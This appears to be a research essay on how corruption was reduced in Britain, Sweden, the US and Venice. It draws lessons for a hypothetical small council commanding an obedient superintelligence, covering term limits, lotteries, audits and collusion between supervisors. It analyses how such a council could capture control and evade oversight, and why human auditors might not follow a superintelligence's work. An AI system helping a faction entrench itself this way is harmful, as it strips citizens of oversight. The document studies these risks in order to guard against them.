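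Until the 1850s, patronage decided who got most British government jobs. In 1854 a government report by Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury's senior official, recommended open examinations and promotion by merit. A new commission began testing candidates in 1855, while newspapers were reporting the army's failures in the Crimean War. In 1870 the government opened jobs in most departments to competition. In *State Building and Capitalism*, Rothstein (1998) says that Britain's civil service had all the marks of a late feudal state until the report. This understates the changes since 1780, but the historians he cites also date an efficient civil service free from patronage to the 1860s.

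William Gladstone, who commissioned the report as chancellor, thought examinations would strengthen the upper classes' hold on senior posts, presumably because their sons had the best schooling.

### Sweden

In the early nineteenth century, a Swedish official might hold five or six full-time posts. He had often paid a post's previous holder to resign, and he lived partly on fees he charged the public. In 1828 a committee of scholars called one of the examinations for the highest posts a pure parody.

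Sweden lost Finland to Russia in the war of 1808–9, and a coup and a new constitution followed. Teorell and Rothstein (2015), in *Getting to Sweden, part I*, argue that this defeat helped the country break with corruption. Rothstein and Teorell (2015), in *Getting to Sweden, part II*, also credit earlier changes in the courts, open parliamentary debate about the problem, and the spread of liberal ideas. Newspapers also applied pressure. Adamson (2014) describes the Stockholm paper *Argus* as a severe critic of the government and its officials in the 1820s.

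| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1845 | The government loses its right to confiscate newspapers, and nobles lose their last legal privileges in senior posts |
| 1855–60 | Regular cash salaries begin to replace fees and payments in kind |
| 1863 | Universities raise their requirements for degrees |
| 1868 | Fees from the public become the state's property |
| 1878–86 | The state ends the purchase of civil posts and introduces pensions |

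Kings had banned the purchase of posts several times, but the bans carried no penalties. Enforcing them would have ruined officials who had paid large sums for their posts and counted on selling them to fund their retirement. In the 1830s and 1840s the state set up funds to repay these officials when they retired, and their successors swore not to ask their own successors for money.

*Partisanship and Unreformed Bureaucracy* (Teorell 2017) found from petitions against election results that election fraud had also largely disappeared by the middle of the century. August Strindberg's novel *The Red Room* (1879) mocks officials as conservative and inefficient but never accuses them of corruption. Rothstein suspects that the public would not have believed such an accusation.

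Rothstein calls the 1860s in Sweden a "big bang", when so many institutions changed at once that people stopped expecting officials to be corrupt. Sundell (2016), in *Anti-corruption reform*, thinks the change was gradual. He measured nepotism by checking whether officials in the same agency shared surnames more often than officials in different agencies. They did in the eighteenth century, and the difference shrank during the nineteenth without a sharp break. Some courts still charged the old fees in the 1940s. Sundell's evidence covers only pay and recruitment, but it is more convincing there than a list of laws, because Swedes had ignored many earlier laws.

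Sundell also found that the reforms suited the old elite. Nobles came to rely on degrees instead of connections. About 20 percent of them held degrees in 1900, compared with 1 percent of the population. They were still heavily overrepresented among officials in 1970.

### The United States

*Corruption and Reform* (Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) used newspapers to estimate how American corruption changed over time. It divided the number of articles that used words such as "corrupt" and "fraud" by the number that used "political". This ratio was above 0.8 in the 1870s and stayed around 0.2 from 1930 until the series ended in 1975.

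Such counts depend on what editors choose to print, and news of the First World War may have pushed corruption off the front pages. The *New York Times* and a large group of small-town papers show almost the same decline, although small papers often copied bigger ones. The decline also fits what historians know about scandals in the period, so it is probably real, even if the index exaggerates its size.

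Corruption in the United States declined even though governments kept growing and there was more to steal, so Glaeser and Goldin credit the harsher consequences of getting caught. New laws banned many corrupt practices that had been legal, and fixed rules replaced politicians' discretion over jobs. In 1870 most newspapers served a party, but by 1920 most were independent, mainly because selling papers had become more profitable than pleasing politicians.

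Different levels of government also began to police one another more effectively. New York City's police could not be trusted to investigate the Tweed Ring, a group of politicians who plundered the city, because many officers belonged to it. A rival politician helped the press expose the ring, and state officials prosecuted it. By 2004, federal officials brought perhaps 80 percent of public corruption cases in the United States.

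### Venice

Venice went in the opposite direction. From 1172, a Great Council of mostly rich merchants limited the power of the doge, the city's ruler. Its sessions lasted a year, and trade kept producing new members. Puga and Trefler's *International Trade and Institutional Change* traces the council's membership from 1261 to 1296. By the mid-1290s, 47 of the 162 families with seats at the start had none, and 50 new families held 13 percent of the seats.

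Powerful families tried to stop the turnover in Venice's Great Council. Four of their motions failed, but on 28 February 1297 the council passed a fifth. Anyone who had sat in the previous four years could return if 12 members of the smaller Council of Forty agreed, while newcomers faced much greater obstacles. By 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had been members could join.

Opponents of the closure of Venice's Great Council forced their way into its chamber in 1300 and staged an armed revolt in 1310, though some historians attribute the revolt to personal or family quarrels. Within a month of the revolt, a new Council of Ten was hunting the rebels, and it later formed its own police force. The Great Council also admitted 107 families that had held no seats just before the closure, including many that could have caused trouble if excluded.

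Nobles then took over the most profitable trade. From the 1320s, only they could bid to run the state's galleys, which carried silk and spices. Commoners took part in 51 percent of surviving contracts for a common type of trading venture from 1241 to 1261, but in only one of those from 1324 to 1342. The republic lasted until 1797 despite this capture.

In Puga and Trefler's model, each member of a council can hold off b opponents because he controls the state's weapons. The members can therefore close the council to new members without losing power if b times their number is at least the number of people who would revolt. If b is 3, a council of 300 can resist 900 opponents but not 1,000. It can solve the problem by admitting 25 of the 1,000, since 325 members can resist the remaining 975.

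Nine councillors facing 9 million opponents would need a b of 1 million. No Venetian noble came near that, but a council with a machine army might. It would then not need to admit anyone, so it could restrict its membership much more tightly than Venice did.

### Why elites extended the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson think European elites gave up power to prevent unrest. Von Knebel repeats a remark attributed to Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's Reform Act of 1832, that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why elites offered the vote and not just money. If crowds can threaten the government in one year out of ten, the rich can promise higher wages that year, but everyone knows the rich will want to break the promise in the other nine. The vote is a more credible concession because it lets poor people protect their gains after the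 threat has passed.

Some statistical evidence supports this. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies close to the riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. But fear can't explain every extension of the vote, and von Knebel doubts that it was the main cause. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives accepted a wider franchise than the Liberals had proposed, largely to beat them in Parliament.

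Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many people who already had the vote stood to gain from extending it to others. Politicians who need only a few voters compete by offering favours to some of them at the others' expense, but once they need many, they do better by offering things like clean water, which most of the elite also wanted.

If elites shared power out of fear, a council of nine with a loyal machine army would have no reason to do so. If Lizzeri and Persico are right, council members who kept losing the competition for favours might want a larger electorate even if they were safe from a mob. But the council's superintelligence could provide clean water without an election, so this motive would be weaker too.

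### Which pressures would still reach the council

War or the threat of war played some part in every recovery in Europe. In 1381 even Venice made an exception to its closure and admitted families that had contributed heavily to the war against Genoa. Olson credited defeat in war with breaking up special interests. A council without strong rivals would not lose a war or need rich families to help win one. If another group had a comparable superintelligence, the threat of war would return, but the council might respond by improving its machines and keep its own privileges.

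The council would have little need for taxes, like the purest oil states. This would remove a reason to bargain with citizens, but also an obstacle to reform. Swedish politicians in the 1830s knew that officials' fees were unpopular, but kept them because the state could not easily raise the money for salaries. The council could pay every official properly from its first day, so poverty would explain less of its corruption and make a weaker excuse for any that remained.

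Revolt would put almost no pressure on a council with reliable weapons, but emigration might put some. Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz found that Swedish districts that lost more people to America later had stronger labour movements, probably because workers who could leave had more bargaining power. Emigration would put pressure on the council only if someone else governed a place worth moving to and the council needed the emigrants' work.

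The press could remain legally free and still lose most of its effect. Journalists exposed the Tweed Ring to voters who could remove its members and to prosecutors who could jail them. If reporters proved that five of nine councillors had taken bribes, the other four could protest publicly but could not outvote them. Exposure would matter more if a court or a citizens' assembly could suspend members and the superintelligence recognised the suspension.

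The American practice of having one level of government police another has the same requirement. During the 1930s, local politicians stood to gain from corrupt welfare payments, while a scandal would have damaged President Franklin Roosevelt's national programme. Glaeser and Goldin describe research suggesting that his administration imposed strict controls for this reason. A world council would have no higher government to restrain it. The founders could create a separate body whose members would be hurt by a scandal and gain nothing from corruption, but that body would need some command over the superintelligence to stop the corruption it found.

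### Reformers inside the ruling group

Rivalry between insiders is the pressure most likely to survive. In New York in the late 1830s, the Democratic machine controlled which banks received charters and took bribes for granting them. The rival Whigs had reason to cut off this income whether or not they were more honest, and they did so by making charters much easier to get.

Self-interest also helped pass the 1883 federal law that introduced examinations for some government jobs. A disappointed office-seeker had murdered President James Garfield, and voters were angry. The Republicans had just lost the House of Representatives and feared losing the presidency next. The new rules would make it harder for Democrats to dismiss Republican appointees.

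The same could happen in the council. If the majority shut four members out of its favours, those four would need only one more vote to ban the favours. A majority that expected to lose power might also prefer strict rules for its successors. But a majority that chose its own successors would have little to fear, and it could offer the most persuasive of the four a share of the favours, as Venice did with its rivals.

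Some reformers acted out of conviction. Rothstein gives a central role to Johan August Gripenstedt, Sweden's finance minister from 1856 to 1866. In December 1865 the House of Nobility voted to replace the old parliament, which gave nobles their own chamber. Because a crowd stood outside, it is hard to tell whether the nobles voted out of conviction or fear, and the new rules still favoured the rich. Trevelyan, too, attacked patronage from inside the Treasury. An obedient superintelligence would carry out a reform that five sincere members wanted, and no department could quietly obstruct it.

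These reformers asked most of the elite for a limited sacrifice, because British and Swedish nobles could keep governing if they passed examinations. A councillor who gave up a stolen majority could not regain it that way, and so would need enough conviction to accept a much larger personal loss.

### Better advice and cheaper compensation

A superintelligence might well make recovery easier. It could quickly design a pension scheme like the one Sweden took decades to create, and warn members early that a privilege was becoming entrenched. MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also suggests giving citizens superintelligent advisers to help them keep power widely distributed. Such help would be most useful where people tolerated a bad system because they did not know how to replace it. It would be less useful against corrupt councillors, who already understand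 their own scheme.

A superintelligence could also compensate losers in ways that no Swedish fund could. Rulers sometimes refuse to leave office because they fear prison or revenge. The superintelligence could guarantee a retiring councillor's safety, income and medical care for life, and later councils might be unable to cancel the guarantee. Such a promise could end a captured majority's control peacefully, though members who expected it might take less care to stay honest.

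MacAskill thinks abundance makes sharing attractive. Writing about countries racing to build superintelligence, he argues that a guaranteed 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it. Both have the same average value, but the guaranteed share carries no risk of ending up with nothing. A corrupt majority that saw a 20 percent chance of losing everything should therefore accept such a deal. If it saw only a 0.1 percent chance, risk would give it little reason to give up a fifth of the pie. It might still do so out of generosity, because keeping the last fifth of so much wealth would hardly improve its members' lives.

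However, sharing wealth is easier than sharing control. Five members who gave away a fifth of their wealth would still be rich, but if they gave away one of their five votes, they would lose their majority.

### Commitments that expire

MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people reauthorise them, for example after 20 years. The period could also depend on the amount of computation done, so that the review would come sooner if AI sped up historical change. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

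Planned reviews might help even if nobody knew what was wrong. Glaeser and Goldin summarise research by Werner Troesken, who found that American water services improved when cities took them over in the early twentieth century, and again when cities moved away from public ownership 75 years later. Each type of ownership may have suited its time. Another explanation, drawing on Olson, is that any large change temporarily disrupts corrupt arrangements.

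MacAskill's main example is Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The permanent agreements took effect four years later and gave the United States less voting power. Forethought notes that the temporary terms had helped persuade other countries to join. But the United States also needed those countries, because a global network is of little use without ground stations and customers abroad. The council would not depend on its partners in this way.

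Venice is a less encouraging precedent. Membership of its Great Council had to be renewed every year, and in 1297 the sitting members, who could legally change the rules, made their own renewal almost automatic.

Suppose the council's charter expires after 20 years unless a large assembly of citizens renews it. In the nineteenth year, five members order the superintelligence to delete that clause. If it obeys any five members on every subject, it will comply. The clause might still have helped, because deleting it is an unmistakable sign of bad intentions, and one of the five might back out. But it would not stop five members who were determined to stay on the council.

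The clause would bind the nine councillors only if the superintelligence treated their authority as ending on a fixed date, much as officials stop obeying a president whose term is over. It would also have to refuse orders that extended their authority indirectly, such as orders to build a successor without the clause or to replace the assembly with the councillors' friends. The superintelligence could still be obedient, but the nine would share command of it with the citizens who could renew their authority.

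Regular reviews can reverse capture only if a captured council cannot cancel them. Suppose an honest council has a 1 percent chance of being captured each year, and a review every 20 years detects any capture and restores an honest council. The council would then be captured about 9 percent of the time, on average. If a captured council could cancel its reviews, the chance that the council was captured would reach 87 percent after 200 years.

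Citizens would also have to be free to refuse to renew the council. If hospitals and power stations stopped when the charter expired, people might renew a corrupt council just to keep them running. The founders could prevent this by having the superintelligence continue essential services under a caretaker chosen by lot, who could give orders only about those services.

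## Studies of rotation and term limits

An expiring charter puts the whole council up for renewal at once, but founders could also replace its members a few at a time. Rotation moves officials between posts on a schedule, and a term limit caps how long one person may hold an office. Reformers use both to break up the long relationships that make corruption easy and to stop incumbents from entrenching themselves. The drawbacks are that experienced people leave and that officials who cannot run again have less reason to please voters.

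### Bribery between strangers

In 1998 the German government told its ministries to regularly rotate staff in posts at risk of corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea on students in Bonn, and a journal published the results in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

Half the students played firms and half played officials for 30 rounds. A firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, an invented currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, and an official who accepted received three times the bribe. The official then made either an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, or a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. A corrupt decision also took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

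Suppose the firm pays a bribe of 6. If the official decides in its favour in return, each of them ends the round with 48 talers. But she could keep the bribe, decide honestly and end with 54, leaving the firm with 28. An official who meets the same firm 30 times would lose later bribes by cheating it, while one who is randomly assigned a new firm every round has little to lose.

In Abbink's experiment, the average bribe fell from 2.93 talers with fixed partners to 1.65 with changing ones, and the share of rounds in which officials made the corrupt decision fell from 43.3 to 14.3 percent. These are large effects, but a real ministry cannot pair an applicant with an unfamiliar official for every permit, and the experiment left out the cost of training people for new jobs. Abbink also points out that bribes have swayed the choice of Olympic host cities, where the two sides deal with each other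 only once.

Later experiments mostly had similar results. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but it reduced how many bribes officials accepted.

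That variation matters for the council because AI could make corrupt deals more reliable. A firm's AI system might hold a payment and release it only after a councillor voted as promised, so strangers could make a deal without trusting each other. Rotation would also do little about relationships that outlast any one councillor. If the secretary who drafts the council's orders keeps her job for thirty years, she can introduce each new member to the old arrangements.

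### What American legislatures lost

In the early 1990s, 21 American states adopted term limits for their legislators, most often about eight years. *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) compared states with and without limits, using a questionnaire sent to all 7,430 state legislators in 2002. About 40 percent replied, according to the documentation for the *2002 State Legislative Survey*.

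Term limits had almost no effect on what kind of people won office. Members paid less attention to their own districts. Governors and civil servants gained influence over legislation, while majority party leaders and committee chairs lost it. Carey, Niemi and Powell thought in an earlier book, *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, that legislative staff might also have gained power. The findings about influence all rest on legislators' opinions.

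A 1990 ballot measure limited California legislators to six years in the Assembly and eight in the Senate. *Adapting to Term Limits* (Cain and Kousser, 2004) examined state budgets line by line and found that, after the measure, the legislature changed far less of what the governor proposed. It also asked agencies for less follow-up information and ordered fewer audits. A training course for new members did not raise the share of their bills that passed. But the same measure cut spending on legislative staff, with most of the cuts falling on nonpartisan experts, so the loss of veteran members may explain only part of the decline.

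Rotation disrupted relationships in the legislatures, much as it did in the laboratory. Niemi and Rulison (2011), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, report that newcomers needed lobbyists' information more than veterans had, but trusted lobbyists less, and that some interests lost the advantage of old friendships with powerful members. They found no clear evidence that the resulting laws were better or worse; the main damage was to the legislatures' oversight of the executive.

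An obedient superintelligence would remember past decisions and advise newcomers as well as veterans, so the council would lose much less expertise through rotation than California did. But the superintelligence might not restore oversight. A legislator who must leave in six years gains little by spending two of them learning how an agency hides its costs, and a perfect archive would not give her a better reason to do so. Newcomers also couldn't check the superintelligence's account against their own memories. If permanent staff decided what went into each new member's briefing, frequent turnover would shift power to them, as it did to governors and civil servants in the states.

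### Mayors without another election

Brazil first let mayors seek a second consecutive term in the 2000 elections. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used federal audits of randomly chosen municipalities to compare 270 first-term mayors, who could run again, with 206 second-term mayors, who could not. The auditors' findings linked 5.5 percent of the money they examined to corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4 percent under second-term mayors. After adjusting for other differences between the mayors and their towns, Ferraz and Finan estimated that mayors who could run again stole 27 percent less.

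Ferraz and Finan tested whether second-term mayors stole more because they had had more time to learn how. The gap between first-term and second-term mayors remained when they compared mayors with equal political experience, and when they compared towns where the previous mayor had narrowly won re-election with towns where he had narrowly lost. They could not rule out learning completely. The gap was small in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, perhaps because the threat of exposure or prison also deters mayors who cannot seek re-election.

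A term limit would remove the nine councillors' incentive to please whoever decides on reappointment. If a faction of their colleagues decides, a single non-renewable term would make each member more independent. The councillors face no voters, so a term limit would not remove any electoral incentive, and the Brazilian evidence is a warning mainly for founders who want a large electorate to choose the council.

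Very short terms have a separate drawback. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina* describes two natural experiments that Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi studied. When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, voters elected all 254 deputies at once. To stagger later elections, a lottery gave half of them two-year terms and the other half four-year terms. In 2001 another lottery gave 71 senators terms of two, four or six years.

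Politicians with longer terms worked harder during their first two years. They scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the lower house and 0.46 higher in the Senate on an index of effort that combined measures such as attendance and bills. Deputies with four-year terms attended 57 percent of committee meetings, compared with 51 percent for those with two-year terms, and nearly twice as many of their bills passed.

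Campaigning does not seem to explain the difference, because senators with six-year terms also outworked those with four-year terms when neither group was campaigning. Dal Bó and Rossi concluded that people put more effort into projects when they expect to still be in office when the results arrive. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, found a similar pattern in three US states where a lottery gave senators two-year or four-year terms. Those with two-year terms abstained more and introduced fewer bills.

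A superintelligence could draft proposals for a lazy council member, so attendance and bill counts would be weak evidence of how the council is working. The explanation that short terms discourage long-term work applies better, since a member with two years left would have little personal reason to order work whose benefits are twenty years away. Olson similarly argued that an autocrat who expects to lose power soon has reason to take what he can. Both arguments favour fairly long terms that members cannot renew.

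### Who fills the empty seats

Suppose a council has nine members who each serve nine years, with one seat falling vacant every year, and a faction with no seats gains control of appointments. Without breaking any rule, the faction will have a majority after five years and every seat after nine. If members served for life, it would have to wait for them to die or resign, which could take centuries if medicine had ended ageing. Term limits therefore make it harder for members to entrench themselves but easier for whoever appoints them to capture the council. They also make a captured council easier to repair, since honest appointers could regain a majority in five years.

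Ancient Athens dealt with this problem by filling most offices by lot. Each year a lottery chose 500 citizens, 50 from each of ten tribes, for the council that prepared business for the citizens' assembly, so outgoing members could not choose their successors. Nobody could serve on the council more than twice in his life. Athenians still elected their generals, who could serve year after year, presumably because they thought war required skill. Athens also barred under-secretaries, who worked as clerks, from serving the same board of officials twice. The founders of a council that commands a superintelligence could apply the same rule to its secretary.

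If a lottery fills the nine seats, the faction's chance of gaining a majority depends on its share, p, of the people in the draw. It gains a new majority in a given year if it holds four of the eight continuing seats and a supporter replaces an opponent in the ninth. The probability of this is 70p⁵(1 − p)⁵.

| Faction's share of the pool | Share of years in which it has a majority | Average time between new majorities |
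|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 2,400 years |
| 20% | 2% | 136 years |
| 30% | 10% | 35 years |
| 40% | 27% | 18 years |

A faction with a fifth of the pool would thus wait more than a century, on average, instead of five years. That may still be too short for a body meant to last for centuries, because a single lucky majority could abolish the lottery. The Athenian council's 500 seats protected it much better, since a faction with a fifth of the pool would practically never get a majority. Founders who want nine people to make daily decisions could let the thousand randomly chosen citizens control the rules of selection.

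The table also shows why control of the pool matters. A registrar who disqualified enough of the faction's opponents to raise its share of the pool from 20 to 40 percent would cut the average wait from 136 years to 18.

Founders could instead split the power to appoint. Italy does this for its constitutional court, where the president, parliament and senior judges each choose five of the fifteen judges for a single nine-year term. If three bodies took turns filling the council's seats, a faction that controlled one of them could never appoint more than three members. A faction that controlled two would get its fifth seat in the seventh year. Splitting appointments protects the council only while the three bodies stay independent of one another and of the councillors they appoint.

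### Enforcing a limit on the people in command

Presidents often try to outstay their terms. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, examined 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's final permitted term was due to end between 2000 and August 2018. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay, or about half outside the strongest democracies. Two-thirds of the 60 attempts succeeded.

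These presidents used five methods that were at least arguably legal, rather than simply ignoring the constitution, and each method has an equivalent for a council.

| Method | Attempts | Success rate | Equivalent for the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% | Five members vote to lengthen their terms |
| Have the limit reinterpreted, usually by courts | 6 | 83% | Five members order the superintelligence to adopt a new reading of the charter |
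| Install a successor they can control | 6 | 33% | A departing member passes her seat to an aide |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% | The council replaces its charter and counts terms from zero |
| Delay elections | 3 | 100% | The council declares an emergency and postpones the next appointment |

Most of the success rates for evading term limits rest on a handful of cases, but the reasons for failure are informative. Colombia's constitutional court was the only court that stopped a president, and courts helped the president in 30 percent of the successful attempts. Popular resistance defeated most of the other failed attempts. In Paraguay and Burkina Faso, protesters set fire to the legislature. A council with machines loyal to it would have little to fear from such a crowd, so it could probably evade a limit more easily than these presidents could.

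All sixteen attempts to abolish presidential term limits by amendment succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen attempts to add a term failed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that presidents who were less sure of their power asked only for an extra term.

Officials who can change their own term limits may extend them, as New York City's council did. The city's voters set a limit of two terms in 1993 and refused to extend it in 1996, but in 2008 the city council voted 29 to 22 to allow a third term. Two years later, voters restored the old limit by three to one, though the measure still let officials already in office serve three terms. Niemi and Rulison note that the new law also restricted incumbents' ability to change the limits that applied to them. A similar rule would help the council of nine, where every member would gain from a longer term, but members could still lengthen the terms of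 relatives they expected to succeed them.

A temporary limit might provoke less resistance than a permanent one. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit if they can hope to return to office. Rival politicians can also gain strength while the president is away. A councillor who expected to live for centuries would lose little by spending nine years out of office. But she would probably keep her friends on the council and among its staff, so a temporary limit would do less to end corrupt relationships.

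As with an expiring charter, the superintelligence could enforce a term limit by no longer counting a member's vote after her last day, provided that no five members could change that date or the number of votes an order needs. The founders must also decide what happens when a replacement is late. If the old member stays until her successor arrives, a faction has a strong reason to invent delays. If the seat stays empty, a faction that blocks every appointment will lose its own seats as its members' terms end, but after five missed appointments only four councillors would remain, too few to give the superintelligence any order.

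## Trials of audits and the problem of a superior servant

A term limit removes honest and corrupt councillors alike. Auditors are supposed to catch the corrupt ones, and economists have tested how well they do it in Indonesia, Brazil and India. The auditors there checked village officials, mayors and factory owners, who all answered to someone more powerful.

### Roads, town halls and factories

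In late 2003, 608 Javanese villages were about to surface dirt roads with money from a national programme, typically about $8,800 per village. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) describes choosing some of the villages at random and telling them before building began that government auditors would certainly check the project. The chance of an audit stayed at about 4 percent in the other villages.

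To get his own measure of theft, Olken had engineers dig ten small holes at random places in each road, measure the layers of sand, rock and gravel, and estimate what the road had cost. They also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears when nobody steals any. On average, about 24 percent of the money was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points.

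Almost 20 percent of the road spending was still missing in the villages that expected auditors. The auditors found faults in 90 percent of these villages, but most were procedural, such as a missing receipt, and such faults seldom prove theft. Officials may also have switched to favours the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, a large change when only 30 percent of households had such work. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimated that missing spending there fell to about 6 percent.

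He also tried getting villagers to monitor. Sending out hundreds of invitations raised attendance at public meetings by about 40 percent but did not measurably reduce the total amount missing. Anonymous comment forms helped only where schools handed them out, because village leaders could otherwise steer the forms to their own supporters.

Brazil's random audits of municipalities, which also supplied the data on second-term mayors, began in 2003. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made legal action 20 percent more likely. Avis and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the reduction to mayors' fear of legal consequences, and found less evidence that audits worked through elections. Where local media could spread the news, an audit of one municipality also reduced corruption in neighbouring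 ones by 7.5 percent.

Permanent staff may respond less to audits than mayors do. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied bureaucrats under the same Brazilian audits. The only short-run improvement they found was in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. This suggests that auditing the nine councillors may not also keep their secretary honest.

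The Indian trial dealt with corrupt auditors. Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. An audit firm could lose its licence for false reports and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, but factories still chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements. Duflo and colleagues report that auditors put 7 percent of plants over the limit for particulates when the true figure was 59 percent.

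Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed how about half of 473 factories were audited. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year the most accurate auditors earned more. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest people.

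The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the factories got them all at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak alone. If factories still chose their auditors, for instance, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat measurements.

### What made the audits work

In the successful audits, the people being audited did not choose or pay their auditors. Brazil's auditors get their jobs through a competitive examination, earn high salaries and work in teams of 10 to 15. Their headquarters randomly selects which projects they inspect. A council that hired its own auditors would be like the Gujarati factories that chose and paid theirs under the old rules.

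The auditors also dealt with facts that somebody else could check, since another engineer could dig another hole in the road. An auditor could similarly find out who received the treatment for ageing first and which councillors knew them. It would be much harder to show that a flood defence plan was worse than it should have been because a councillor's cousin owned land nearby.

Finally, the people audited in these trials answered to someone who could punish them. Prosecutors could charge Brazilian mayors, voters could remove Javanese village heads, and Gujarat's regulator could have a factory's electricity cut off. A council that commands a superintelligence has nobody above it unless its charter gives someone the power to punish it.

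These trials measured theft and false reports, so they can only illustrate how audits might affect the risk of capture. At the 1 percent yearly risk used earlier, a council has a 63 percent chance of being captured within a century. Audits that reduced the yearly risk by 8 percent, the size of the effect in Brazil, would lower this to 60 percent. An 80 percent reduction, the size of the fall in false reports in Gujarat, would lower it to 18 percent. Founders therefore have more to gain from making auditors properly independent than from just having audits.

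### The price of an auditor's silence

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, explains why supervisors often protect the people they supervise. His model has a principal (such as a factory owner), an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sees more of the work than the principal can. In his example, the supervisor is a production engineer who samples a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty.

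If the owner could see every payment, she could get honest reports from the engineer for a flat wage, because he would gain nothing by lying, and she could reward the worker according to those reports. But the worker can secretly bribe the engineer to overlook faults, and a flat wage gives the engineer no reason to refuse. In the extreme case, where the owner observes only delivery and the engineer can always understate the faults, his reports are useless to her however much she pays him.

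The version that Tirole published in 1986 assumes that the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. The owner can then prevent collusion by paying for damaging evidence. Let B be what the agent would lose if the supervisor reported him, and k the fraction of a secret payment's value that reaches the supervisor. The most the agent can usefully offer is worth kB to the supervisor, so the supervisor's reward for reporting, R, has to satisfy:

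R > kB

If a worker would lose a $100 bonus and k is 0.5, the auditor's reward only has to exceed $50. If five councillors would lose command of a superintelligence, and that command is worth $1 trillion a year to them for ten years, B is $10 trillion. The auditor's reward would then have to exceed $5 trillion, far more than any government has ever offered an official.

Even if the founders could promise such a sum, the council might control the treasury that had to pay it. The reward would also tempt auditors to invent evidence, which a superintelligence could make very convincing. Tirole expected secret payments to be mostly in forms other than money. Councillors could offer an auditor's children seats on the council, give her a treatment that nobody else could provide, or threaten her, which would require no bribe.

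The founders could make silence harder to buy by increasing the number of people who can expose the council. If any of 1,000 people could expose it alone, the councillors would have to bribe all of them, and offering each a reward of just over $5 billion for coming forward would be enough to outbid the councillors. With a million people, the reward would be about $5 million. Publishing the council's records therefore makes bribery unaffordable as well as informing voters. Tirole's argument also supports rotating the auditors, since secret bargains are easier to keep in long relationships.

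### Guards for the guards

Someone also has to audit the auditors. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), takes this problem from the Roman poet Juvenal. If every guard needs another guard, no finite number of guards is enough.

Hurwicz thought the chain could end in several ways. Voters can stand at the top, because they suffer from bad government and can dismiss the officials who supervise everyone else. The chain can also end with ambitious officials. In his example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, until judicial officials set up a sting that also advanced their own careers. Or three guards could watch one another in a circle.

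The council could defeat each of these safeguards. It faces voters only if the charter provides for elections, and an ambitious official might get further by pleasing five councillors than by arresting them. A circle of guards works only if being watched reliably keeps each guard honest, and Tirole's argument suggests that the three guards would do better to agree to ignore one another's misconduct.

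Hurwicz put more weight on people he called intervenors, who want the rules to work and have enough power or standing to make others follow them. He believed that a small number of such people exist. If 5 percent of people would expose the council whatever it offered them, one auditor chosen at random would probably not do so, but a group of 100 would have a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one who would. This calculation fails if the councillors choose the auditors, since they will look for people who are unlikely to challenge them.

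Some rules need no guard because a device can enforce them. Hurwicz gives the example of car parks where devices slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. He considered such devices perhaps the least important answer to the question of who guards the guards, which was reasonable for human institutions in 2007. They matter much more to a council whose orders all pass through a machine, because the machine can make some violations impossible. But somebody still has to stop the council from ordering the device's removal.

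### Work that auditors cannot follow

Olken's engineers understood roads at least as well as the villagers who built them, but human auditors of the council would be checking work that no human could do. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who has the information. An auditor with a legal right to inspect everything could have almost no real authority over a superintelligence's work.

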